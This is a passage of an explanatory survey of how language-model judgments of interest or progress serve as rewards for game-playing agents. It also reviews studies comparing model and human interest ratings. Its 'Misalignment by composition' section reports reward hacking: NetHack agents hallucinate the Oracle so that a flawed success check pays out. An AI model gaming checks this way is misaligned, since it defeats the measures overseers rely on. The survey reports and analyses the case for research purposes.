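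Each player is accompanied by a pet. Killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills from the player, and agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games. Agents trained on Motif's reward did so in 33.4% of games, with wide variation. Klissarov and colleagues present this as evidence that the agent follows human intuition. The language model did give messages about kicking a kitten some of its lowest ratings, but the threshold turned those ratings into zeros, so the agent received no penalty for hurting the pet. The agents may have spared it mainly because Motif's reward gave them no reason to kill it.

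Changing one or two sentences in the prompt substantially changed the agents' behaviour. Compared with a prompt without hints, a prompt favouring gold led agents to collect 106% more gold, one favouring combat led to 150% more kills, and one favouring going down the dungeon led to 17% more descents. The combat prompt also raised the ranking of messages about attacking the pet, so a general instruction to fight was evidently enough to override the model's tendency to disfavour harming animals.

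### Misalignment by composition

One task rewarded the agent for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both Motif's reward and the task's own reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but Klissarov and colleagues watched them play and saw that they almost never left the first level. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

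The agents had learned to hallucinate the Oracle. An agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster containing a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made other monsters appear as random characters. It then approached a monster without attacking, even if the monster attacked first, and waited for the monster to look like the Oracle. The success check only tested whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so the agent received the reward.

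Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning bad behaviour that emerges from combining two rewards that each lead to good behaviour on their own. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. With Motif's reward added, agents learned to fight and survive long enough to find it, and the task reward then gave them an incentive to use it.

The definition understates the role of the task reward, which already contained the flaw. That reward looked harmless on its own because no agent trained on it alone was capable enough to exploit the flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, reports a similar explanation, that the model's preferences may have made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. On this account, the case is ordinary reward hacking by an agent that explored better than its predecessors, and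 any equally good explorer might have found the same trick.

When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same, the new agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. A small change in the language model's preferences was enough to decide whether the agent cheated. The rewording had no significant effect on game scores, the usual measure of performance, so the scores wouldn't have revealed the change in behavior. Klissarov and colleagues also changed the success check so that it ignored hallucinating agents, and Motif still solved the task, though less often.

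### ONI and judgments made during training

Motif needs its collection of messages before training starts. Zheng and colleagues point out that gathering it took a billion steps of play by agents already learning from the game's score. This weakens the claim that Motif works without a reward from the game. ONI avoids the problem by sending messages to a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, while the agent plays. The model labelled about 810,000 messages during two billion steps of training, or roughly 0.04% of what the agents saw.

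ONI uses its main prompt to have a language model judge whether a message is helpful for progress towards the game's goal. Helpful here means helpful for solving the game, and being informative to the player doesn't count. The prompt's examples of extremely helpful messages are about killing a goblin and gaining a level, hearing someone count money, and picking up five gold pieces.

Zheng and colleagues tried three ways to turn the language model's answers into reward. The simplest stores each label in a table and gives a reward of 1 when a message labeled helpful appears again. The second trains a small network on the same labels so that it can also label messages the language model hasn't labeled. The third compares pairs of messages, as Motif does. All three divide the reward by the cube of the count.

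The second version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle. When agents trained without any reward from the game, it beat Motif on three of four measures (experience, depth, gold and places explored). It performed about as well with 1% of its labels. The lookup table came close when it had all its labels, and comparing pairs brought no significant gain. At least in the early part of NetHack, a yes-or-no judgment carries nearly all the useful information. A larger language model doesn't always help. Klissarov and colleagues got better results from larger versions of Llama 2, but Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

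### Intelligent Go-Explore

Go-Explore, the predecessor of this system, also returns to saved states, but it takes random actions from there. Researchers had to write rules for each game to determine which states to save and which to revisit. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a state could count as new if the agent had reached another location or was carrying more keys. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 make these decisions and choose the actions.

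The filtering prompt defines an "interestingly new" state as a novel one that is relevant to the task or could lead to further stepping stones. This definition includes usefulness for a known task, and it should exclude a state that is beautiful but meets neither condition.

Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's decisions one at a time with simple alternatives. The table gives success rates in percent. In the Game of 24, the system must combine four numbers to make 24. The BabyAI task is to put one object next to another, and the cooking game takes place in a text-based maze of rooms.

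| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random choice of state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Every new state saved | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| All three changes | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| Earlier Go-Explore | 38 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-4's choice of actions mattered most in all three games. Its judgments about states clearly helped in BabyAI, where choosing states at random cut success from 84% to 48%. The other differences are less certain, since there were only 25 runs each of BabyAI and the cooking game. Filtering also kept the archive manageable. Without it, the BabyAI archive grew to about eight times the size.

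The earlier Go-Explore revisits rarely used states more often, but it also acts at random, so its poor results are weak evidence about how well it chooses states. Combining GPT-4's actions with that rule would have better tested whether GPT-4's judgment of which states are promising adds anything. In another text game, where the agent searches a maze for a coin, GPT-4 kept choosing rooms with unexplored exits and discarding those without any. A standard search algorithm does the same without a language model, although GPT-4 arrived at the strategy without being given it.

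### Rewards based on judgment since 2025

All four of those systems used models that are now out of date. *SENSEI* is the most direct successor to Motif, and it does use judgments of interestingness. A vision-language model compares pairs of images from the environment to judge which is more interesting, and a smaller network learns from these comparisons to score images. The agent also learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, so it can estimate how interesting a predicted situation would be before reaching it.

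*SENSEI* combines the score with a second reward for uncertainty. The agent first tries to reach a state with a high interestingness score, then explores from there toward states where its predictions are least certain. In two environments, this agent collected more task reward while exploring than Plan2Explore, a leading method that seeks out uncertainty.

Other recent systems use similar methods to judge progress. In *RetroAgent* (2026), a language-model agent reflects on each attempt and estimates how close it came to success. If the estimate beats the best previous result on the same task, the agent earns an intrinsic reward equal to the improvement. A failed attempt can therefore earn a reward, but repeating it earns nothing. This resembles a reward for learning progress, except that the agent judges its own progress.

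*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also learns from a model's preferences between observations, but it pays for them differently. If $\Phi(s)$ is the learned score of a state, moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

With this kind of shaping, an agent gains reward when it moves to a state the model prefers and loses about as much when it moves back. The gains and losses nearly cancel over a whole episode, so the best policy for the task stays the same. Errors in the model's preferences can slow learning but shouldn't give the agent a new goal. With Motif, by contrast, an agent keeps the reward for opening a door even if the door leads nowhere. Shaping only works if there is a task reward, because the model's preferences serve only to guide the agent towards it.

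Systems that use a model to filter an archive ask more directly about interestingness. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), a model decides whether a new set of test tasks is "interestingly new" compared with its three closest neighbours. This decision determines whether the tasks enter the archive, but it isn't used as a reward. Rewards based on a model's judgment are common when the learner is a language model, but the judgment is usually about something other than interestingness. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list such judgments as one of three main sources of reward, alongside fixed rules and networks trained on labelled preferences, and the judgments they describe are about quality or preference.

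### Novelty rewards without a judge

Other researchers have continued to improve formulas for novelty. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) gives a vision-language agent a bonus for prediction error. The agent is a foundation model, but its reward does not depend on its judgments of what is interesting. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) rewards an agent for reaching states that give little information about what follows. The aim is to find unexpected states without drawing the agent to random ones.

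Randomness remains a problem for intrinsic rewards. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) studies a small world in which an agent can inspect something or leave it alone. Over 64 steps or more, an agent that maximises a standard count-based bonus always skips the inspection. Rewards for surprise suffer from the noisy-TV problem even when the agent already knows the odds of each outcome.

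The weight of a novelty reward can also be hard to control. *Venture* (2026), which trains robot policies, measures novelty against a running average of recent experience and aims to keep the novelty reward in each episode at a tenth of the reward for a success. In the next four rounds of training, the novelty reward fell to 4% or 5% of the success reward. With different starting values for the average, it rose to more than twice the success reward from the fifth round on, which would have given an agent good reason to neglect its task.

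Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, avoid some of these difficulties by measuring which parts of a program have run. Their system, JAMEL, explores web applications. At each step it adds up the lines, branches, statements and functions that have run at least once:

$$C(t)=\text{lines}(t)+\text{branches}(t)+\text{statements}(t)+\text{functions}(t).$$

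The agent earns 1 if its action raises $C(t)$ and 0 otherwise. A page that shows random pictures should soon stop yielding reward, because the same code displays all of them. The total also carries over when the browser returns to the start page, so the agent can't earn the same reward again. ELLM's rule and Motif's count apply only within an episode, so the agent can collect the same rewards again in each new game.

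JAMEL uses this reward to select examples for imitation, rather than training on it directly by reinforcement learning. A general-purpose language model first explored 86 applications while the system recorded which actions ran new code. Tian and colleagues cut off each episode after its last rewarded step, which left 24,000 examples, and trained a smaller model to imitate the actions. JAMEL also compresses each past step into a single vector, so the agent can remember what it has tried without rereading a long history.

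On ten unseen applications, JAMEL triggered new code in an average of 20.7 out of 50 steps. Two other open-weight agents averaged 8.4 and 5.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 20.9 when given screenshots and its full history, but it processed about 22 times as much input as JAMEL. JAMEL did worst on crowded pages where a pop-up window blocked the buttons behind it.

The reward needs no judge, but human and model preferences still affect the result. Every branch of a program exists because a developer thought it worth writing, so code coverage reflects human judgments of what matters. The training examples also came from a language model's choices, and the filter could only keep or discard actions that model had already chosen. A preference for certain buttons or pages could pass from the larger model to the smaller one as long as it led to running new code.

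Code coverage also doesn't measure how useful or interesting a discovery is. An action that triggers an unfamiliar error message counts as much as one that completes a purchase, whereas a model asked to rate progress or interest would probably score them differently. Tian and colleagues measured success by the same coverage they used to select training examples, so their results don't show whether the agent's discoveries were useful or interesting. They also didn't compare coverage with a model's judgment as a source of reward for the same agent.

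## What the prompts and environment rules say about each drive

In most of the training experiments, the designers gave the language model some idea of what to favour. They published many of these instructions, along with their changes to the games. These documents show which drives they wrote in or ruled out before a model judged anything.

The table grades four systems and gives the phrase or rule behind each grade. Two of the grades are provisional, because prompts alone can't separate them. "Carried in" marks a drive that appears in a model's published output without being requested in the prompt. "Left out" means only that the drive has no clear place in the prompt, the rules or the published output. The OMNI and ELLM columns describe the Crafter experiments unless a cell names another world. The OMNI-EPIC quotations come from a version of the prompt without the instructions about learning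 progress.

| Drive | Voyager | OMNI | OMNI-EPIC | ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Written in: "discover new things" | Left out: the prompt mentions only skills | Carried in once: a search task pays for exploring new areas | Left out: the prompt requests only "the best actions" |
| Self-improvement | Written in: "become the best Minecraft player in the world" | Written in: "learn as many different skills as possible" | Written in: "master a diverse set of interesting tasks" | Left out: each query concerns only the current scene |
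| Better tools | Written in: "upgrade my equipment and tools" | Left out: the sample answers favour anything new | Carried in once: a box serves as a step | Left out: no sample answer makes a tool |
| Resources | Written in: "look for rare resources" | Ruled out beyond the first: "collect 2 wood: False" | Ruled out: no tasks that involve carrying | Ruled out beyond the first: repeats earn nothing |
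| Control over future options | Left out, though one sample question comes close | Left out in Crafter; written in for BabyAI: "ready to solve new skills" | Left out | Left out |
| Self-preservation | Mostly ruled out: no shelter "even if it's at night" | Ruled out: no need for food or defence | Written in as an option: "a survival reward" | Written in by example: "Eat plant"; repeats earn nothing |
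| Goal preservation | Left out: every query restates the goal | Left out: the curriculum assigns the task | Left out: each robot has one task | Left out: the goals change with the scene |

### Knowledge, skill and tools

The fifth of eight numbered rules in Voyager's curriculum prompt is that the next task GPT-4 proposes should be "novel and interesting". Under the same rule, the agent should look for rare resources, upgrade its equipment with better materials, discover new things and avoid doing the same thing repeatedly. Wang and colleagues thus included three instrumental drives in their definition of "interesting". When GPT-4 proposes an iron pickaxe, it may be following this rule rather than anything it learned from human writing about interest.

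The rest of the prompt has the same emphasis. At first, the inventory shown to GPT-4 includes only logs, planks, sticks, crafting tables, furnaces, dirt, coal, pickaxes, swords and axes. Nearly all of these are tools or help to make them. A separate prompt has GPT-3.5 write questions about the game and gives it twelve good examples. Five are about tools or equipment, such as the advantages of a stone pickaxe over a wooden one, and one is about finding food. GPT-4 should also tell the agent to open any chest whose contents are unknown, which serves the drives for both information and resources.

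OMNI's Crafter prompt is much less specific. It tells GPT-3 that the player wants to learn as many different skills as possible, but it defines "interesting" only through three worked examples. Together, the examples label all 15 of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues considered interesting, and they mark a task as uninteresting only if the agent can already do it or a numerical variation of it. In one example, the agent can make two iron pickaxes. The sample answers still mark collecting coal and collecting iron as interesting, although the agent must have collected both to make the pickaxes. The examples therefore teach GPT-3 to look for differences in task descriptions, and they treat making a sword the same way as drinking water. Any emphasis on tools comes from the list of tasks, which Zhang and colleagues took from the game.

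The printed OMNI-EPIC prompt defines an interesting task as one that is new and creative compared with earlier tasks, useful according to humans, fun to watch, and set in a rich environment. It doesn't mention tools. However, in one task published in *OMNI-EPIC*, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump from there onto the wall. The model's reward function gives 5 points for getting onto the box and 10 for reaching the wall. Using a box as a step is a simple kind of tool use. This is weak evidence that the model already had a preference for tools, because it is a single task and the prompt encourages the model to take ideas from video games, where puzzles with boxes are common.

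The same prompt forbids mazes, which are one of the most natural settings for a robot to explore. The table marks information as "carried in" only because the building-search task includes a small exploration reward, and that reward could simply be good design for the task.

ELLM's prompt has the model suggest "the best actions the player can take", given what the player sees and carries. It includes two sample scenes with seven answers in total: eat a plant, drink water, chop a tree, chop grass, attack a skeleton, attack a cow and place a plant. None of these makes a tool, although "make" is on the list of valid actions. This might help explain why the model never suggested a wooden pickaxe. Du and colleagues attribute such gaps to missing knowledge of the game, but a model that imitates the samples would also tend to neglect crafting.

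The other two systems define their criteria more openly in terms of usefulness. Motif's default prompt includes the drive for resources by mentioning gold. Intelligent Go-Explore's definition of a promising state includes the drive for information, but the value of that information depends partly on a task the designers set.

### Collecting and stockpiling

Theories of interest predict that people will find the first log interesting and the tenth boring. Voyager's prompt makes a similar distinction. It treats rare resources as interesting in themselves. A separate rule lets the agent repeat a task only if it needs more materials for something harder. The prompt thus presents rare materials as an end and common ones as a means. Only its treatment of common materials matches Bostrom's account, in which an agent wants resources because they help with something else.

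Wang and colleagues also reduced the agent's need to stockpile. After each program, the agent takes back its crafting table and furnace, so it doesn't have to keep making new ones. In one sample answer in the critic's prompt, the task is to put useless items in a chest, and the critic rejects the attempt because 28 of the agent's 36 inventory slots are still full and the limit is 20. It recommends depositing items such as a copper block, feathers and leather. The agent would still own these items, so the rule limits what it carries rather than what it accumulates.

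OMNI's treatment of repeated wood-gathering as boring is one of the few omissions that the designers justified by human interest, and the one best supported by theory.

ELLM omits stockpiling for another reason, its filter against repeating a goal within an episode. Du and colleagues expected this filter to discourage agents from chopping four trees in a row, so they made that a later test, called "Deforestation". They also cut the wood needed for a crafting table from two pieces to one, to make training easier for every method. Their agents therefore had less reason to gather wood than players of the original Crafter, whatever goals the language model suggested.

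The robot in OMNI-EPIC can push objects but can't pick them up, and the printed prompt forbids tasks that would require it to. Because this restriction comes from the robot's body, even a model with a strong preference for collecting tasks would have had little opportunity to show it.

### Shelter, hunger and death

Theory also predicts that human interest will not cover survival. Several systems do omit survival, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with interest.

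The clearest example is Voyager's seventh rule, which tells GPT-4 not to propose building or digging a shelter, even at night. The rule's stated reason is that the agent wants to explore and doesn't want to stay in one place, which sounds like curiosity overriding caution. But the prompt for GPT-3.5's questions forbids questions about building a shelter because building is too hard for the agent. The eighth rule would exclude shelters anyway, since it bans all placing, building, planting and trading tasks on the grounds that the critic can't confirm them from the agent's status. The version of GPT-4 that Wang and colleagues used couldn't process images, so it couldn't see whether a wall had been built.

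Two of these three reasons are matters of convenience, and those two alone would have been enough to exclude shelters. *VoyagerVision*, a later version of Voyager, supports this reading. It supplied screenshots and encouraged building, and its agent built things. The rule about verification was also broader than necessary. The critic's prompt includes a sample planting task, which the critic accepts because there is farmland and wheat nearby. Wang and colleagues evidently thought the critic could sometimes check planting, though this test would also pass an agent standing near wheat it hadn't planted.

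Voyager's prompt partly covers survival. It instructs GPT-4 to tell the agent to put on better armour if it has some, and the suggested task formats include killing monsters and cooking food. The agent obtained cooked meat or fish in all three runs and a white bed in two. A bed lets a Minecraft player sleep through the dangerous night. These items might reflect a concern for survival, but a bed is also a new item, and the prompt favours new items. The published lists of obtained items don't show whether the agent ate the food or slept in the bed.

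GPT-4 also had little information about danger at the start. Its prompt includes nearby creatures only after the agent has completed five tasks, and health and hunger only after fifteen. Until the fifteenth task, GPT-4 could not have known that the agent was starving and proposed a meal for that reason. Wang and colleagues introduced the information gradually so that the agent would begin with basic skills, and they apparently did not count staying fed among the first of these.

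Even when the information arrives, the test for eating is unreliable. Under the critic's prompt, any eating task counts as successful if the hunger bar is at its maximum of 20, so an agent that started with a full bar would pass without eating anything.

The agent loses very little when it dies. It returns to life near the closest ground and keeps its inventory, whereas a player in an ordinary game drops everything. Wang and colleagues say this is so that exploration can continue uninterrupted. GPT-4's prompt doesn't mention the rule, so GPT-4 may well have assumed that death had its usual consequences, and the rule is therefore not evidence of GPT-4's preferences. But because of the rule, a curriculum of needlessly dangerous tasks could still produce a long list of items, so Voyager's results are poor evidence that its judgments of interestingness keep an agent alive.

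OMNI removes survival from Crafter and keeps 15 of the original 22 tasks. It explains that survival requires "off-topic" skills and adds noise to the measurements, since an agent that could make a wooden pickaxe might fail because it was unlucky in a fight. The choice is reasonable for an experiment about curricula, and it doesn't depend on what people or language models find interesting.

The one survival task that remained, collecting a drink, is among the 15 interesting tasks, and the 90 boring ones include collecting two to ten drinks. A second drink is redundant in a world without thirst, but in the original game the player has to keep drinking to stay alive. A curriculum that almost never assigned a second drink there would neglect a skill the agent needed. Whether repeating a task is boring or vital depends on the game's rules, which OMNI's prompt to GPT-3 doesn't include.

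BabyAI and the simulated kitchen are simpler cases because their prompts describe worlds with doors, keys, food and appliances but no hunger, enemies or damage to the agent. Even a judge that gave survival a high weight would have no survival tasks to recommend, so the environments explain why survival is missing.

ELLM accounts for survival more than Voyager or OMNI does. Each scene description includes the agent's condition whenever it is below its maximum, so the model is told when the agent is hungry. Eating and drinking are among the sample answers, and "sleep" comes first in the list of valid actions. But because of ELLM's filter, drinking water earns a reward only once per episode, even if the agent gets thirsty again and the model suggests it again. The system can reward the first meal as a discovery but not the regular meals that keep an agent alive. This follows from a rule against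 repetition and doesn't seem to have been intended as a judgment about survival. It closely matches the prediction that an agent with borrowed curiosity would have little reason to keep eating the same meal.

Du and colleagues also increased the damage the agent does to enemies to make training easier. When they reran the comparison without this change or the crafting table's reduced material requirement, the methods ranked in the same order, with only minor changes in performance. The simplifications probably don't explain why ELLM explored better than the novelty methods, although they reduce the pressure to learn self-defence.

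OMNI-EPIC is the only system whose prompt mentions a survival reward, though it doesn't request one. The prompt's rule is that if a task includes a survival reward, the episode should end only when the agent fails. Otherwise, finishing the task would stop the reward. The model didn't always follow this rule. In one published task, the robot gets a point for every step it stays on the platform while it knocks down a tower of ten blocks, and the episode ends when the tower falls. This creates the same incentive to stall as the task of pushing a cube into a target zone. In the task with the box and the wall, the episode continues after success, as the prompt requires.

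The description of the tower task says that the survival reward is meant to encourage steady progress. So staying on the platform was intended as a means to the task, but the reward function rewards it for its own sake. The intention may have come from the model or from the sample tasks it imitated. A task about knocking over dominoes has no such reward, which suggests that the model didn't add one automatically. The prompt also tells the model to ensure that its designs pose no harm to humans, but this has no bearing on whether the robot values its own survival.

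### Keeping options open and keeping goals

The drive for control over future options hardly appears in these prompts under any name. The clearest statement is in OMNI's BabyAI prompt, where the agent should learn a wide range of skills so that it is ready for whatever "someone might ask it to perform" and can transfer what it has learned to other environments. This makes interest almost entirely instrumental, because a skill's value lies in preparing the agent for tasks that nobody has chosen yet.

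Readiness of this kind consists of abilities, while control, as Tarsney and others use the term, also includes the agent's position, such as being near an exit and out of a pit. OMNI's prompt encourages the agent to become versatile, but not to avoid situations with few ways out. Intelligent Go-Explore's criterion comes closer to including position, since it favours states that could lead to further new states. But the system can return to any saved state, so an irreversible mistake does little harm and the system has no need to avoid traps.

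Voyager's prompts contain only a hint of this drive. One sample question for GPT-3.5, about which tasks become possible after crafting a wooden pickaxe, treats a tool as something that opens up options, but GPT-4's rules don't define interest that way. The rule against staying in one place discourages holding a secure position.

None of the four systems in the table includes a drive to preserve goals, because their structure makes one unnecessary. Voyager's prompt restates the agent's ultimate goal every time GPT-4 chooses a task, so the goal persists without any effort by the agent, which has no opportunity to defend or change it. OMNI assigns a new task for each attempt, and ELLM updates its suggestions as the scene changes. The BabyAI prompt describes the ideal agent as one prepared to take on other people's requests, which is close to the opposite of protecting a goal. A model might prefer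 to keep its goals if it had the chance, but a prompt about doors and coloured balls would not reveal that preference.

### From wording to preferences

A prompt shows what the designers requested, but a model can follow some parts of it much more closely than others. The printed OMNI-EPIC prompt forbids tasks that involve picking things up, yet the long run produced a clean-up task that required the robot to pick up bricks. Voyager's GPT-4 was instructed to keep tasks achievable but sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game. A model that can overlook an explicit ban can also give little weight to a phrase such as "rare resources". The grade "written in" therefore shows that a drive could have influenced the agent, but not how much it did.

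Sample answers make the weights even harder to estimate. ELLM's second prompt had fewer samples and longer instructions, so comparing it with the first doesn't show which words mattered. Both of its sample answers, eating a plant and attacking a skeleton, have some connection to survival, so even this prompt doesn't show what the model would have suggested without such examples.

Crafting games create a further difficulty because they are built to reward tools and resources. A Minecraft player who wants to see as many different things as possible needs better pickaxes to reach them. A judge with no particular preference for tools would still recommend them often, because they lead to more novelty. The same applies to Crafter. Wang and colleagues told their comparison agents to explore the world and get "as many items as possible", and measured exploration by counting different items. Curiosity,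 tool-making and resource collection are almost impossible to tell apart on that measure.

By contrast, the designers often made survival less important for practical reasons, so a judge that valued it would have had less effect on the results. The table matches the theoretical prediction that human interest favours tools and neglects survival, but much of that pattern would appear even if the language models had no preferences, because the people who wrote the prompts and modified the games introduced it.

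### The missing control

A better test would run the same judge with permanent death and without the words in its prompt that suggest a drive. For Voyager, the prompt would still ask for novel and interesting tasks, but it would omit the phrases about rare resources, better equipment and becoming the best player. It would also omit the bans on shelter, building and planting and the sample questions about tools. The prompt would include the agent's health and hunger from the first task. The run would end if the agent died, and the prompt would include that rule. Researchers would then count how often GPT-4 proposed tools, stockpiles, food and shelter.

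The experiment would also need a version in which death is harmless and GPT-4 is told so, because permanent death gives every judge a reason to keep the agent alive. Even a judge that valued only novelty would recommend a meal if starvation would end the agent's discoveries. If GPT-4 proposed food and shelter only when death was permanent, it would be treating survival as a means to other ends. If it still proposed them when death was harmless, that would suggest it had brought a preference for survival itself to the task, or at least a habit learned from guides to the game. Running both versions with and without the drive words would give four conditions, which could also show how much of the interest in tools depends on the prompt.

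Zhang and colleagues tested part of this design in three shorter runs with hunger and enemies restored. OMNI kept its lead, so its advantage doesn't depend on a safe world. But they report only success rates on tasks, not whether GPT-3's judgments changed or whether OMNI's agents lived longer. A test of preferences would have to tell GPT-3 the agent's condition and have it choose between tasks such as sleeping, eating and mining.

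*OMNI-EPIC* includes a control that removes the request for interesting tasks from the prompt and leaves the environment rules unchanged. A test for drives would do nearly the opposite, keeping that request and removing other parts of the prompt. The published measures also concern variety and progress rather than drives. Someone could count how many tasks from each version involve tools, exploration or a survival reward, which would take much less work than a new experiment.

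Motif comes closest to combining the two changes, because Klissarov and colleagues also tested a prompt without the hint about monsters, gold and stairs, and death ends the game in NetHack. However, the language model judged progress rather than interestingness. Staying alive is part of making progress in NetHack, so the model could favour survival without rating it as interesting.

Du and colleagues also mention a method by Choi and colleagues that has a language model classify states as safe or unsafe and rewards the agent accordingly. They consider this a subset of the common-sense behaviour that ELLM should produce. Such a method can show that a model can identify danger when prompted about safety. The control described here would test whether danger affects the model's judgments when it is prompted only about what is interesting.

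## Studies comparing model and human ratings of interest

The systems described so far assume that a language model has learned what people find interesting, but their designers hardly tested this. OMNI's hand-built oracle, for example, represented only the researchers' own view. Later studies compared models' judgments with people's, but they used mathematics problems, photographs, research ideas, theorems and sentences, so their results apply to game-playing agents only by analogy.

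### Agreement with the average person

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people with college mathematics experience to rate problems based on American school competitions. Each person saw 10 of the 18 problems, thought about each for at least a minute, and rated how interesting and difficult it was from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems, most of them 20 times.

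The researchers averaged the ratings for each problem and calculated $R^2$, the square of the correlation between the human and model averages. It ranges from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. The models' values were between 0.48 and 0.78. When the researchers split the human raters into two random halves, $R^2$ between the halves' averages was 0.72. A model can exceed that figure because the whole group's average is steadier than the average of half the group. The best models therefore predicted average opinion about as well as another group of people would have. But the sample had only 18 problems, and one of them, the sum 28 + 13, was included to catch careless raters and is so dull that it makes agreement easier to reach.

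*Visual Interestingness Decoded* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2025) first asked paid online workers and GPT-4o whether each of 1,000 Flickr photographs was interesting, with five answers per photograph from each. Both said yes to nearly all of them. Among photographs on which at least four of the five answers agreed, the workers' answer was yes for 99.9% and GPT-4o's for 95.3%. GPT-4o matched the human majority on 92.9% of all the photographs, but this is weak evidence of shared judgment, because a program that always answered yes would also have scored well. Llama 3.2, which said yes even more often than GPT-4o, matched it on 97.1%.

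This habit could weaken any system that relies on a yes-or-no judgment. In the *OMNI-EPIC* run described earlier, GPT-4o rejected only one proposed task as uninteresting, but it can be more selective. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model invented test tasks for another and kept only those it judged "interestingly new" compared with similar tasks in the archive. With GPT-4o in both roles, 1,330 tasks passed in 5,000 rounds. The archive was much larger than in the *OMNI-EPIC* run, which probably made it easier to find a reason to reject a task.

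Abdullahu and Grabner got more informative answers by asking which of two photographs was more interesting. At least four of five workers agreed on 56.3% of the 2,500 pairs. GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the 36% of pairs for which it chose the second image both times. On the rest, GPT-4o matched the human majority 66.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its agreement was 73.8% when the workers largely agreed and 56.5% when they didn't. Scoring the dropped pairs at 50% would lower the overall figure to about 60%.

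On the pairs where the workers largely agreed, picking the photograph with more Flickr comments matched their choice 68.0% of the time, so GPT-4o did only modestly better than a crude measure of popularity. The human answers were also rough. Workers earned one cent per answer, and some explained their choice with a single word, such as "NEAT".

In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) used much better qualified raters. They recruited 110 research group leaders from the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, who rated 4,451 project ideas written by GPT-4. Each idea combined the rater's recent work with that of another researcher. On a scale from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"), the average rating was 2.40 and the most common was 1. About a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5.

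GPT-4o then judged pairs of these ideas, using the titles of the rater's recent papers to predict which the rater would prefer. A scoring system like the one used for chess players turned the results into a ranking. Gu and Krenn measured its quality by the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If $x^+$ is a randomly chosen idea that got a 4 or 5, $x^-$ is a randomly chosen idea that got a lower rating, and $s$ is the model's score, then, leaving ties aside,

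$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr\left[s(x^+)>s(x^-)\right].$$

The score is the share of idea pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the group leaders did, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. GPT-4o scored 0.674 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.604. A small neural network scored 0.632 using only statistics about how the ideas' concepts appear in the scientific literature, though it was trained on the group leaders' ratings, which GPT-4o never saw. These results show that interest is partly predictable, but a judge that orders about a third of such pairs wrongly is a noisy source of reward.

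### Matching the average and matching the spread

A model can predict the average human rating perfectly without coming close to any one person's rating. Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 20, 80 and 80, and a model rates it 50 four times. Both averages are 50, but each person's rating is 30 points from the model's.

Mishra and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch with the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of $n$ ratings, one sorts each set from lowest to highest, pairs them off in order, and averages the gaps:

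$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|h_{(i)}-m_{(i)}\right|,$$

where $h_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest human rating and $m_{(i)}$ the $i$-th lowest model rating. In the example, every gap is 30, so the distance is 30 points. The table gives the average distance over all the problems.

| Compared with human ratings | Distance in points |
|---|---|
| People, one half against the other | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 |
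| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 |
| o3 | 21.9 |
| Best combination of models | 9.1 |

Mistral 7B was the only single model whose confidence interval overlapped with that of the human halves. It is one of the smallest and weakest of the twelve, and some of the variety in its answers may be inconsistency. The best combination pooled the answers of three Mistral models and o3. Mishra and colleagues picked it from about 4,000 combinations, but the distance stayed at 9.1 when they chose the models using some problems and tested them on others. Pooling GPT-5 with o3 hardly helped (the distance was 20.6), presumably because their answers were too similar.

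Newer models may be even more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the sentences picked by 18 model versions from 11 companies with those picked by readers. On the study's scale, agreement is 0.040 between two readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024, and 0.178 between two models from 2026. Newer models also agree more with readers, but only up to about the level at which two readers agree with each other. That level shouldn't be a hard limit, because a model that had learned the average reader's taste could predict individual readers better than they predict one another. The models seem to be converging partly on a taste of their own. This evidence is indirect, because the readers may have picked sentences for reasons other than interest.

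Using one model to check another is less useful when they have similar preferences. If the two models in *OMNI-EPIC* share blind spots, the one that judges tasks is likely to approve tasks that the other should not have proposed.

A designer might try to make a model judge interest as a particular group would by describing that group in the prompt. Abdullahu and Grabner instructed GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, in one of two age groups. With obvious images, it followed stereotypes, preferring a car as a man and a pink flower as a woman. With everyday photographs, the researchers removed pairs where image order affected the answer, which left only 116 of 500. All eight personas gave identical answers on these. The remaining pairs may have been the ones with the most obvious answers, but the result still suggests that a short description isn't enough to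 change whose interest the model represents.

What counts as interesting can depend on which company's model is used. Lu and colleagues prompted models to invent interesting new tasks. When they replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.5, the number of tasks that passed the filter rose from 1,330 to 2,873. The tasks also included more abstract and interdisciplinary subjects, such as biology inspired by quantum physics.

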